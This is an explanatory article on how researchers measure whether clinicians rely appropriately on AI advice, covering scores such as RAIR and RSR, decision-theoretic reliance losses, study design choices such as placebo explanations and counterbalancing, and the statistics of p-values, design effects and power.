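RAIR (relative AI reliance) and RSR (relative self-reliance) both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on both. Someone who accepts all the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never changes an answer has the reverse. A person who tosses a coin at every disagreement with the AI would get about 0.5 on each. In general, people who follow a fixed share of the advice regardless of its quality have scores that add up to about 1.

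So neither fraction means much without the other. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Without explanations, the average RSR was 72% and the average RAIR was 30%. Participants therefore followed wrong advice 28% of the time and right advice only 30% of the time, which means they mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers, however, took the high RSR to mean that participants could largely recognize wrong advice.

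People who also saw which words had influenced the AI followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. This gap is better evidence that people could tell good advice from bad, but the rise in RAIR was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the researchers tested the two fractions separately, not the gap between them.

### One hundred cases

To see how the scores relate, suppose a clinician and an AI each judge the same 100 scans as normal or abnormal. Both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the clinician is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, the clinician would get 70 right and the AI 80. They disagree on 30 scans, and the clinician keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her.

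Without explanations, her RAIR and RSR are both 0.6, so she adopts the AI's answer on 12 of the 20 scans where only the AI is right and keeps her own on 6 of the 10 where only she is right. With explanations, her RAIR rises to 0.8 and her RSR falls to 0.4, so she adopts the AI's answer on 16 of those 20 scans and keeps her own on 4 of those 10.

| Score | Without explanations | With explanations |
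|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Agreement with the AI | 86% | 92% |
| Switch fraction | 53% | 73% |
| Right advice followed, at disagreements | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed, at disagreements | 40% | 60% |

With explanations, the clinician is no better at telling good advice from bad. She follows right advice 20 percentage points more often than before, but she also follows wrong advice 20 points more often. Her accuracy rises only because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so she gains four scans by following right advice and loses two by following wrong advice. A paper could truthfully report that explanations improved her accuracy, but if she had been right in 20 of the disagreements and the AI in 10, the same change in behaviour would have lowered it from 78% to 76%.

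Real experiments produce this pattern too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from under 1 to about 33 percent for RAIR and from 1 to about 25 percent for RSR.

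The term "over-reliance rate" can refer to very different numbers. In the condition without explanations, the clinician ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 14 of the 20 scans where its advice was wrong. She was already wrong on ten of those 14, and the AI changed her mind on the other four. The traditional definition counts all 14, which gives a rate of 70%. If the researchers count only scans where she was first right and the AI wrong, the rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the same four scans by all 30 initial disagreements, which makes it 13%. Each definition is defensible, but readers cannot compare rates from studies that use different ones.

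The two fractions can be combined into one ratio, but a higher ratio does not always mean higher accuracy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so a value above 1 means that people follow right advice more often. In the example, adding explanations lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.33, although accuracy rises and the difference between the rates stays at 20 points. A clinician who followed right advice 20% of the time and wrong advice 10% would have a higher ratio, 2.0, but an accuracy of only 73%.

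Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call reliance appropriate only if the clinician with the AI beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone. To beat the AI alone, the clinician has to rescue more cases from its errors than she spoils by rejecting its right answers:

RSR × (cases where only the clinician was first right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

Without explanations, the clinician corrects 6 of the AI's errors but wrongly overrides 8 of its correct suggestions. With explanations, she corrects 4 and wrongly overrides 4, so she only matches the AI's 80% accuracy. By this standard she does not rely on the AI appropriately in either condition. Even with explanations, the hospital would get the same accuracy if she accepted every suggestion without reading it.

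This standard is demanding because it requires the AI's errors to be ones a person can recognize. If the AI fails at random and nothing in the scan reveals the error, Schemmer and colleagues accept that the best policy is to follow either the clinician or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. A low RSR might then reflect the kind of errors the AI makes more than any fault of the clinician's.

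### When the answer is a number

RAIR and RSR can only be calculated when answers are either right or wrong. For estimates of fetal age, Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the model's accuracy with the clinician's own. They count a clinician as relying on the model if her final estimate is closer to the model's than her first one was. Her reliance is appropriate if she moves closer when the model's estimate was nearer the truth than her first, and doesn't move closer when it wasn't.

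For example, a clinician first estimates an age of 24 weeks, the model estimates 28 and the true age is 30. The model is closer, so she should move towards its estimate. A final estimate of either 25 or 28 counts as appropriate reliance, because the definition depends on the direction of the change and not its size. Staying at 24 counts as under-reliance.

The definition gives an odd result when the clinician and the model err in opposite directions. Suppose the true age is still 30 weeks, but the clinician first estimates 29 weeks and the model estimates 32. If she then moves to 30, she is exactly right, yet this counts as over-reliance because she moved towards an estimate worse than her own. Nicolson and colleagues state that they assess whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. But combining two estimates that err in opposite directions is one of the main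 ways a second opinion helps, so it seems wrong to count it as a mistake.

Chance also affects the score. The clinicians saw each image again at least a day later, and people who judge an image by eye rarely give the same estimate twice. A clinician who ignored the model and judged every image afresh would move closer to the model's estimate on about half of them, and some of that movement would count as appropriate reliance. Because chance would already produce a score above zero, the 66% that the clinicians scored with predictions alone is less impressive than it seems. Researchers could measure this effect by having clinicians judge the images again without the model.

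### Separating how often from which cases

All the definitions of appropriate reliance so far depend on hindsight. Suppose that when a doctor and an AI disagree about a certain kind of scan, the AI is right nine times in ten, and the doctor can't tell which cases it gets wrong. She should follow it every time. When the AI is wrong, her RSR falls and most researchers would record over-reliance, although she made the best decision available to her. Fok and Weld call reliance "outcome-graded" when it is judged by how the case turned out, and "strategy-graded" when it is judged by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the doctor.

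In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed the strategy-graded approach into a set of calculations. The calculations compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. This separates following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it on the wrong cases.

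The calculation starts with the reliance level, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For simple decisions, this is the same as the switch fraction. It also needs three reference scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

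The two losses are then:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

In the 100-case example, accepting every AI suggestion gives a baseline score of 80. If the ideal decision-maker always knew who was right, the benchmark would be 90, since both answers are wrong on ten scans. To reach 90, she would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Without explanations, the real clinician follows it in 16. If she chose perfectly, the AI would be right in all 16 and she would wrongly reject its answer in only four others, for a score of 86. With explanations, she follows it in 22. At least two of those must be mistakes, so her best possible score is 88.

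| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI followed, out of 30 disagreements | 16 | 22 |
| Constrained benchmark | 86 | 88 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0.8 |

She improves only because she follows the AI at a better overall rate. Her discrimination loss is eight scans in both conditions, or 0.8 of the ten-scan gap between baseline and benchmark. Under these definitions, she also goes from under-relying on the AI (16 is fewer than 20) to over-relying on it (22 is more than 20), though she ends up closer to the ideal rate.

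The two losses call for different remedies. A hospital could reduce reliance loss by telling clinicians how accurate the tool is overall. To reduce discrimination loss, it would need to tell them where the tool fails, which most explanations don't do. Guo and colleagues note that popular methods such as SHAP describe how the model reached its prediction, and suggest showing how the model's predictions relate to the truth.

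Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, none with clinicians. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI slightly too often, which the original researchers had suspected was why explanations failed to help, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain little from consulting them, so no explanation could have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone. Displaying the AI's accuracy led to a lower discrimination loss than displaying a heatmap did, with a similar reliance loss.

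The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. When people made their own prediction before seeing the advice, they relied on it at closer to the ideal rate, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

The framework can also account for how serious each error is. In the 100-case example, suppose that whenever only the AI was right, the clinician had raised a false alarm, and whenever only the clinician was right, the AI had missed a cancer. Explanations then spare four patients an unnecessary follow-up but cause two more missed cancers. If missing a cancer is five times as bad as a false alarm, the explanations do more harm than good, even though accuracy rises from 78% to 80%. RAIR and RSR would show which kind of error had increased, but someone still has to decide how much each kind matters.

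The method's main weakness is its benchmark. A benchmark of 90 is an upper limit, because nobody can know in advance who will be right on every scan. Some of the AI's errors may look just like its successes, in which case part of the discrimination loss is unavoidable. Guo and colleagues suggest a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group, but it requires a lot of data, and a reader study with ten clinicians and 65 images may not have enough. The framework also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates that fall between the two.

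### Who the scores have been tried on

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies from 2018 to the end of 2025 that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13, RAIR in ten and RSR in nine. Only eight measured under-reliance separately. Twenty studies collected a decision before showing the advice.

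Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, mostly workers recruited online. The novices judged hotel reviews, identified birds, planned trips and solved logic puzzles. Two studies were about prescribing drugs, but the participants were crowd workers. The review lists only one study, by Cabitza and colleagues, that had both a medical diagnosis task and the system's intended users as participants. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The search relied on terms such as "appropriate reliance" and "over-reliance", so it could have missed clinical studies that count the same errors under other names. The review still shows where researchers have developed and tested these scores.

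The formulas work just as well for doctors, since the only inputs are a first decision, the advice, a final decision and the correct answer, but results from novices are much harder to transfer to them. A novice who rejects wrong advice about a bird may be guessing, whereas a radiologist who rejects a wrong finding may have seen that it is a shadow from a rib. The radiologist could therefore have a higher RSR, and she could have a lower RAIR because she is used to being right. An explanation that persuades one of them may also have no effect on the other.

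Expertise also leaves fewer cases to count. If a specialist is right on 95 of 100 scans before she sees the advice, and the AI is right on four of the other five, only those four scans count toward her RAIR, and changing her mind about one of them shifts it by 25 percentage points. Researchers can include more difficult scans and more AI errors to increase the number of cases that count, but then accuracy and agreement in the study no longer match those in a hospital.

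In medicine, the correct answer is also often uncertain. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these scores for tasks with a fixed right answer, which text from generative AI often lacks. An AI-drafted discharge summary might contain nine correct statements and one wrong dose. A doctor who signs it follows good and bad advice in the same decision, and there is no agreed way to score that with RAIR and RSR.

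## How study design shapes trust and reliance scores

The same clinicians can have different trust and reliance scores for the same tool, depending on how researchers design the study. The most important choices are what researchers compare explanations with, the order in which clinicians see each version, whether clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and how often the advice is wrong.

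### The comparison condition

When a study compares explanations with no AI at all, the measured effect of the explanations includes the effect of the prediction, as the ultrasound study illustrated. Without a prediction-only condition, explanations therefore look better than they are whenever the advice is useful, and worse if it does more harm than good.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which AI predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Without the condition with predictions alone, the paper notes, crediting the explanations for the improvement would have been "a reasonable but flawed inference".

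In a recent study with a similar result, primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from images, some with an AI prediction alone and some with a text explanation by a large language model (LLM) as well. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the explanations did harm. But researchers who had tested only the version with explanations could have credited the explanations with the 17.7% improvement.

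Trust scores need a second AI condition even more than reliance scores do. Clinicians working without AI have no system to rate, so a study that tests only one version of a tool can report an average trust score, such as 5 out of 7, but has no other score to compare it with.

An explanation gives clinicians information, but it also puts more on the screen and makes the system look more thorough. A prediction-only condition can't separate these effects, so researchers can add a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no useful information about the case. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested a nutrition recommender on 30 people in three groups, who got no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation. Stated trust was similar with the placebo and the real explanation, but with about ten people per group,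 the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports an experiment where people solved puzzles with help from an AI agent. They were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones, but those who got useful explanations scored higher on the puzzles. So the satisfaction ratings did not reflect a difference in quality that affected performance. However, placebo explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so this experiment is weak evidence that they raise ratings.

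Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested text explanations of energy forecasts on LLMs in place of human readers. The explanations did not make the LLMs more accurate on any of five tasks, but they raised the LLMs' reported confidence. A placebo control showed that this increase came from the presence of text rather than its content. The same control would work in a study with doctors, though these results are not evidence about them.

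None of these three experiments involved clinicians. For a radiologist, a placebo could be a plausible-looking heatmap from another patient's scan. A heatmap that highlighted the shoulder in a search for lung cancer would lower trust simply because it looked wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite work on saliency methods whose images did not depend on the model, so some clinicians may already have seen placebos by accident.

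Studies also need to control for tone. In *Authors’ Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond to a letter about their study of a decision support system that used an empathic style. They accept that this style could make inaccurate advice harder to question, and say they compared ways of delivering explanations and did not evaluate appropriate reliance.

### Order and practice

In the breast cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 clinicians went through five stages in a fixed order, with ten ultrasound images in each. They began without AI, then saw the model's classification, then probabilities as well, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally a version that marked areas of high and low confidence. Before the last stage, they had judged 40 images, 30 of them with AI advice. The model was 81% accurate overall, so about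 six of those 30 suggestions would have been wrong.

By the time participants saw explanations, practice could have made them more accurate and familiarity could have raised their trust. Tiredness, or noticing the AI's errors, could have had the opposite effect. The researchers called this an interrupted time series, a design that tests for a jump in scores at each change while accounting for any existing trend. Ten images per stage provide little data for estimating a trend. The ultrasound study and the melanoma study with dermatologists also showed explanations last.

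Studies usually control for order effects by counterbalancing, in which half the clinicians see the explanations in their first session and half in their second. Suppose explanations have no effect, but clinicians score three points higher in their second session because of practice. If everyone sees explanations second, the study will report a three-point benefit. With counterbalancing, half the clinicians score three points higher with explanations and half score three points lower, so the average difference is zero. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) combined a counterbalanced order with a results-only condition.

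This is a crossover design, which medical researchers also use to compare drugs. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a crossover trial can in theory use half as many participants, or fewer, and still be as precise as a trial with separate groups, because each person serves as their own control. Needing fewer people is a big advantage when the participants are busy specialists.

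Counterbalancing works less well when one version has a lasting effect, known as carryover. Clinicians who see heatmaps first may learn something that those who start with predictions alone do not, such as that the model mistakes a certain kind of shadow for a tumour. If they use that knowledge when they later see predictions alone, the prediction-only condition looks better and the explanations look less useful.

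*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, counterbalanced only part of its reading order. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. They always started without AI and finished with the version that drew a box around the suspected disease, because anyone who had seen the boxes would know where to look in later readings. Only the order of the two AI conditions in between, both without boxes, varied. Three radiologists took them in one order and two in the other, so a simple average over all five would still contain a fifth of any practice effect.

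Those sessions were separated by a washout period of at least a month, to give the radiologists time to forget the images. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found 12 studies with a crossover design, with washout periods ranging from a few hours to two months. The review cites a recommendation of at least two weeks, and warns that people remember difficult cases for longer. But if the gap is very long, a clinician's standards for calling something abnormal may change. The ultrasound study's minimum of one day was short by the two-week standard, although 65 similar images of fetal heads are probably hard to remember.

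A washout period, the gap between sessions with different versions of a tool, does less to reset trust than to help clinicians forget the cases. A doctor may forget a scan within a month but still remember that the tool missed an obvious fracture. Assigning each clinician to just one version avoids this problem but requires more clinicians, partly because people differ in how generously they rate.

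The order of cases also matters. Choudhury and colleagues tracked trust across 21 patient descriptions presented in two fixed series. If everyone in a series reads the same description fifteenth, a drop in trust at that point could come from fatigue or from the advice about that patient. Randomizing the order for each clinician would separate these two causes.

Researchers can also reveal the prediction and the explanation in stages within a single case, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). This avoids comparing different cases or different days. But if the explanation comes after the prediction, participants also get a second look at the case, and some would have corrected their answer without the explanation. To measure that, researchers could give some participants a second look with no new information.

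### One step or two

RAIR and RSR both require a two-step task, in which the clinician records a diagnosis, sees the AI's advice and can then change her diagnosis. In a one-step task, she sees the advice from the start and answers once. Four of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used one-step tasks, often alongside two-step ones.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people in two-step tasks may anchor on their first guess, which keeps their final answer close to it. A doctor who has just typed "benign" may be reluctant to contradict herself a few seconds later. That would lower her RAIR and raise her RSR, even if she was no better at judging the advice. In a one-step task she could anchor on the AI's answer instead, which would raise her agreement with it. The same tool could therefore seem underused in one study and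 overused in another. However, deciding first had both a benefit and a drawback in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, so its effect is not simply a loss of reliance.

One-step tasks have a different weakness in that they can fail to distinguish appropriate reliance from accuracy. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) used a one-step task because people in many real settings see the AI's recommendation upfront. It scored appropriate reliance as the chance that a person agrees with right advice or disagrees with wrong advice. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as accuracy, as the paper acknowledges, so a radiologist who never looked at the advice and got 80% of scans right would score 80% for appropriate reliance.

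Researchers can partly avoid anchoring clinicians to their first judgement by having other clinicians judge the same cases without AI. If 60% of the unaided clinicians and 75% of those with advice give the AI's answer, the advice probably accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. But researchers can't tell from this comparison which clinicians changed their minds, or on which cases. Collecting the first judgement in a separate session, as Nicolson and colleagues did, should weaken the anchoring, but it adds random variation between a person's two estimates.

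Whether a one-step or two-step task is more realistic depends on how the tool is used. Strong and colleagues cite a tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull that worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists, which resembles a two-step task. A sepsis alert may go off before the doctor has seen the patient, which is closer to a one-step task.

Small details of the screen can also affect reliance. In the breast cancer study, clinicians rated their agreement with each suggestion from 1 to 5 and entered their own diagnosis only if the rating was below 3. Disagreeing therefore took more work than agreeing, which probably raised agreement.

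### How often the AI is wrong

Researchers usually decide how many errors participants will see, and such choices can determine whether an explanation appears to help. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers altered the AI's results so that 12 of the 90 were wrong: eight false alarms and four missed cancers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used a simulated AI that, in most experiments, was right exactly 80% of the time.

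Suppose a study has N cases with yes-or-no answers. In R of them, only the AI is right at first, and in W of them, only the clinician is. If an explanation makes her more likely to follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, d, she gains d × R cases and loses d × W:

change in accuracy = d × (R − W) / N

In the 100-case example, d was 0.2, so the formula gives 0.2 × (20 − 10) / 100, the gain of two percentage points. Swapping the 20 and the 10 gives 0.2 × (10 − 20) / 100, a loss of two points.

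The formula can be made simpler. The AI's correct answers consist of R plus the cases that both got right, and the clinician's consist of W plus those same cases. R − W is therefore the difference between their totals:

change in accuracy = d × (AI's accuracy − clinician's accuracy alone)

If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their accuracy, whether it is a heatmap or a memo from the head of department. Papers that report both the AI's accuracy and the clinicians' accuracy without it let readers see which way this effect would push the result.

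Accuracy can rise while clinicians get worse at telling good advice from bad. If they follow right advice 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often, they get two more cases right in the original example and 1.5 more wrong, so average accuracy rises by half a point.

The same problem arises in one-step tasks. Schoeffer and colleagues consider people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and they follow 70% of its advice at random, they will be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An explanation that persuades them to follow 90% of the advice, without helping them judge it, raises this to 66%. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report reliance and accuracy together, since two explanations can produce equal accuracy even if one makes people override the AI more often and the other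 less often.

They also show that when the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, anyone who overrides it more than 20 times will do worse than the AI alone. Even if ten of those overrides correct all its errors, the other eleven or more replace right answers with wrong ones.

One solution is to make the AI about as accurate as the participants. In the study that produced the 80% figure, the aim was to give people no added reason to lean towards the AI or away from it. Matching accuracy also makes the accuracy result easier to interpret. If the two accuracies are equal, following advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, doesn't change accuracy on average, so a gain has to come from following correct advice more than incorrect advice.

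A hospital would normally want a tool that makes fewer errors than the one in a study. It could apply the rates at which clinicians in the study followed right and wrong advice to its own numbers of disagreements between clinicians and the tool, but only if clinicians behave the same way when errors are rarer. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on accurate automation and under-relied on less reliable systems. Stated trust also changed when McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of app as performing well or badly, so trust scores from studies with different error rates are not directly comparable.

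### What a single session leaves out

Written vignettes and archived images let researchers give every clinician the same case, but a clinician who doubts a recommendation can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with physicians, lists among its simplifications that participants had little information about each patient and could only choose whether to give a treatment. The researchers also did not tell participants whether the AI had been validated. They suspect that participants assumed it had, which may have made them follow it more.

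In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed images on their own devices, without the viewing conditions of a clinic. They saw the images of each examination one at a time and could not go back until the end, whereas in practice they would look at them all together. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected. People who cannot see an image properly have more reason to rely on the AI, so the study may overstate how much they would rely on it in a clinic.

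Researchers who simulate an AI can control its errors, but those errors may be unlike a real model's. A real model might fail mostly on blurred images or on patients with metal implants, and a clinician could learn to be careful with those cases. If the researchers scatter the errors at random, she has no pattern to learn, and an explanation is unlikely to help.

The effect of having no real patient is harder to predict. Participants may check the advice less carefully because nobody will be hurt, which would increase over-reliance. They may also override it more freely because they don't have to justify the decision to anyone.

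A single session captures only clinicians' first impressions of an AI tool. The clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* said they would come to trust an AI tool for HIV care only by gradually using it alongside their own judgement. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust dropped sharply after clinicians saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range. An experiment with 20 cases may end before either change happens.

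Evidence from practice is scarce. Only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review had designs focused on implementation, and the reviewers call for studies that follow clinicians over time where they work. One sepsis study recorded how often staff acted on alerts in the hospital's electronic records, and risk-adjusted deaths from sepsis. How often staff act on alerts is a useful measure of behaviour, but like the agreement fraction, it does not show what they would have done without the alert.

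To score appropriate reliance on AI alerts in a hospital ward, researchers would need the doctor's judgement before the alert and a reliable diagnosis afterwards, including for patients who never triggered an alert. The diagnosis may depend on what the doctor did. If she gives antibiotics because of an alert and the patient recovers, it may be impossible to tell whether the alert was right.

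## What the p-values and sample sizes can support

Even a well-designed study tests only some clinicians on some cases, and the scores would have been different with other clinicians or patients. A trust score that is 0.3 points higher with explanations might reflect a real effect or just who happened to take part. Most papers address this with a p-value.

### What a p-value is

Suppose ten doctors rate their trust in a tool with and without explanations, and the average rating is 0.5 points higher with explanations. To calculate a p-value, the researcher assumes that explanations make no difference on average (the null hypothesis), then works out how often chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.5 points in either direction. If that would happen in 3% of such studies, p = 0.03.

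Many researchers misread p-values, and in 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a statement to correct them. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) explains that a p-value is neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance produced the result. A p-value also does not measure effect size, since a tiny effect can have a very small p-value if the sample is large enough.

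Suppose that in 100 studies of explanations, the explanation raises trust in 20 and has no effect in the other 80. If each study has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, which is realistic for ten clinicians, about six of the 20 will get a p-value below 0.05, and so will about four of the 80, by chance. About four in ten of the results with p < 0.05 would then be false alarms.

The 0.05 threshold is a convention. Wasserstein and Lazar quote the statistician George Cobb, who said that many colleges teach it because journals and scientists still use it, and that they use it because colleges taught it to them. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide practically the same evidence for an effect, and the ASA Statement on p-Values warns that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence on its own. A 95% confidence interval is usually more informative because it gives a range of effects reasonably compatible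 with the data.

### How many observations are there?

A p-value also depends on what the researcher counts as one independent observation, which is the unit of analysis. If ten clinicians each rate 50 images, the study has 500 ratings, but a generous rater will be generous on most of the 50. The ratings therefore contain less information about clinicians in general than 500 ratings from 500 people would. The design effect measures how much this matters for an average:

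design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = number of ratings / design effect

Here m is the number of ratings per clinician, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two ratings by the same clinician. If the ICC is 0, the design effect is 1 and each rating counts as an independent observation. If the ICC is 1, each clinician gives the same rating every time, so 50 ratings from one clinician provide no more information than one.

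With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect for 50 ratings each is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 500 ratings are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. A researcher who ignored this would report a margin of error about a quarter of the correct size. Adding images would barely help, because the effective sample from 10 clinicians cannot exceed 10 / 0.3, or about 33, however many images they rate. A large number of images, such as the 1,714 in the melanoma study with dermatologists, is no substitute for a large number of clinicians.

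In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an experiment included in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians written advice on each X-ray. On half the images, they added arrows pointing to the area the advice was based on. The physicians rated the quality of the advice for each case, and the analysis covered 1,332 ratings, six from each of 222 physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for about 31% of the variation that the statistical model left unexplained. This gives a design effect of about 2.5, so the 1,332 ratings carry about as much information as 520 independent ones. For diagnostic accuracy, physicians accounted for only 12% of the unexplained variation and the X-rays for 22%.

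The formula applies to averages and to comparisons between separate groups of clinicians. When the same clinicians rate both versions of a tool, a generous rater raises both averages, so her generosity cancels out of the difference between them. Differences in how clinicians respond to explanations don't cancel out, since explanations may raise one clinician's trust by two points and lower another's by one. A simple solution is to calculate each clinician's average change and test those ten changes, which makes the clinician the unit of analysis.

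A mixed model does this more flexibly. It treats each rating as a sum of parts:

rating = overall average + effect of explanation + this clinician's tendency + this case's tendency + remainder

A mixed-effects model estimates how much clinicians and cases vary, and widens the margin of error accordingly. Gaube and colleagues used one for each outcome. Their models accounted for some X-rays being harder than others, but not for the arrows helping more on some X-rays than on others. On one difficult image, the arrows seemed to help even radiologists substantially. The analysis included only six images, and a different six might have given a noticeably different result.

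Radiology researchers have a family of methods for this problem, called multi-reader multi-case analysis. A hospital wants to know whether explanations will help its own radiologists with its own patients, and neither group was in the study. The analysis therefore treats both the readers and the cases as samples. If R clinicians all judge the same C cases, the uncertainty has roughly this form:

variance of the average effect = (variation between clinicians / R) + (variation between cases / C) + (remaining variation / (R × C))

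The effect of explanations on trust can vary from one clinician or case to the next. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.6 points between clinicians, 0.5 between cases, and 1.0 from other sources. With ten clinicians and 60 cases, the standard error of the average effect is 0.20. Doubling the cases leaves it at 0.20 after rounding, while doubling the clinicians reduces it to 0.15.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. The share of correct predictions about whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65% (p = 0.0431), or 16 more correct answers out of 200. If the test treated the 200 assessments as independent, a design effect of 1.07 would push the p-value above 0.05. With ten patients per physician, a correlation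 of 0.01 among the changes in each physician's answers would be enough.

### Paired answers and numbered ratings

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat paired data as if they came from different people. The lung cancer physicians answered the same questions twice. A test that treated their answers as two unrelated sets of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.10, because it would count differences among physicians and among patients as noise.

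The loss of power from ignoring pairing can be larger with trust ratings, because people differ so much in how generously they rate. Suppose ten clinicians' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions, a correlation of 0.8 between conditions, and an average rise of 0.5 points. A paired test gives p = 0.03, while a test for independent groups gives p = 0.28. Ignoring pairing tends to hide real effects, but treating many ratings from one clinician as independent tends to produce false positives, so a paper that makes both errors can be wrong in either direction.

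Trust ratings on an agreement (Likert) scale have an order, but averaging them assumes that the steps between them are equal, so that moving from 2 to 3 is as big a change as moving from 3 to 4. Suppose four doctors all answer 3 without explanations, and answer 2, 2, 4 and 5 with them. The average rises from 3 to 3.25. But if the step from 2 to 3 is really twice as big as the others, the scale's five points should be worth 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the average falls from 4 to 3.75.

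This problem is worst for a single question with few options, especially if most people choose the top one. An average of many items, such as the 12 in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, can take many more values and usually behaves more like an ordinary measurement. For single questions, researchers can use an ordinal model, which relies only on the order of the answers. Reporting how many clinicians chose each answer is even simpler, and would show that explanations had split the four doctors into two groups.

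### When "no significant change" means little

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the number of clinicians, the significance threshold and the effect size, measured in standard deviations. In a paired comparison, the relevant standard deviation is that of the clinicians' changes in score. The last column below assumes that this standard deviation is 0.8 points on the trust scale.

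| Clinicians in a paired comparison | Smallest average change detected with 80% power | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 standard deviation | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 199 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found a median of ten evaluators, although the samples in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review ranged from 2 to 295. A study of ten has only about a 29% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation. Nicolson and colleagues' finding of no significant change in trust among ten clinicians is therefore weak evidence that explanations had no effect on trust.

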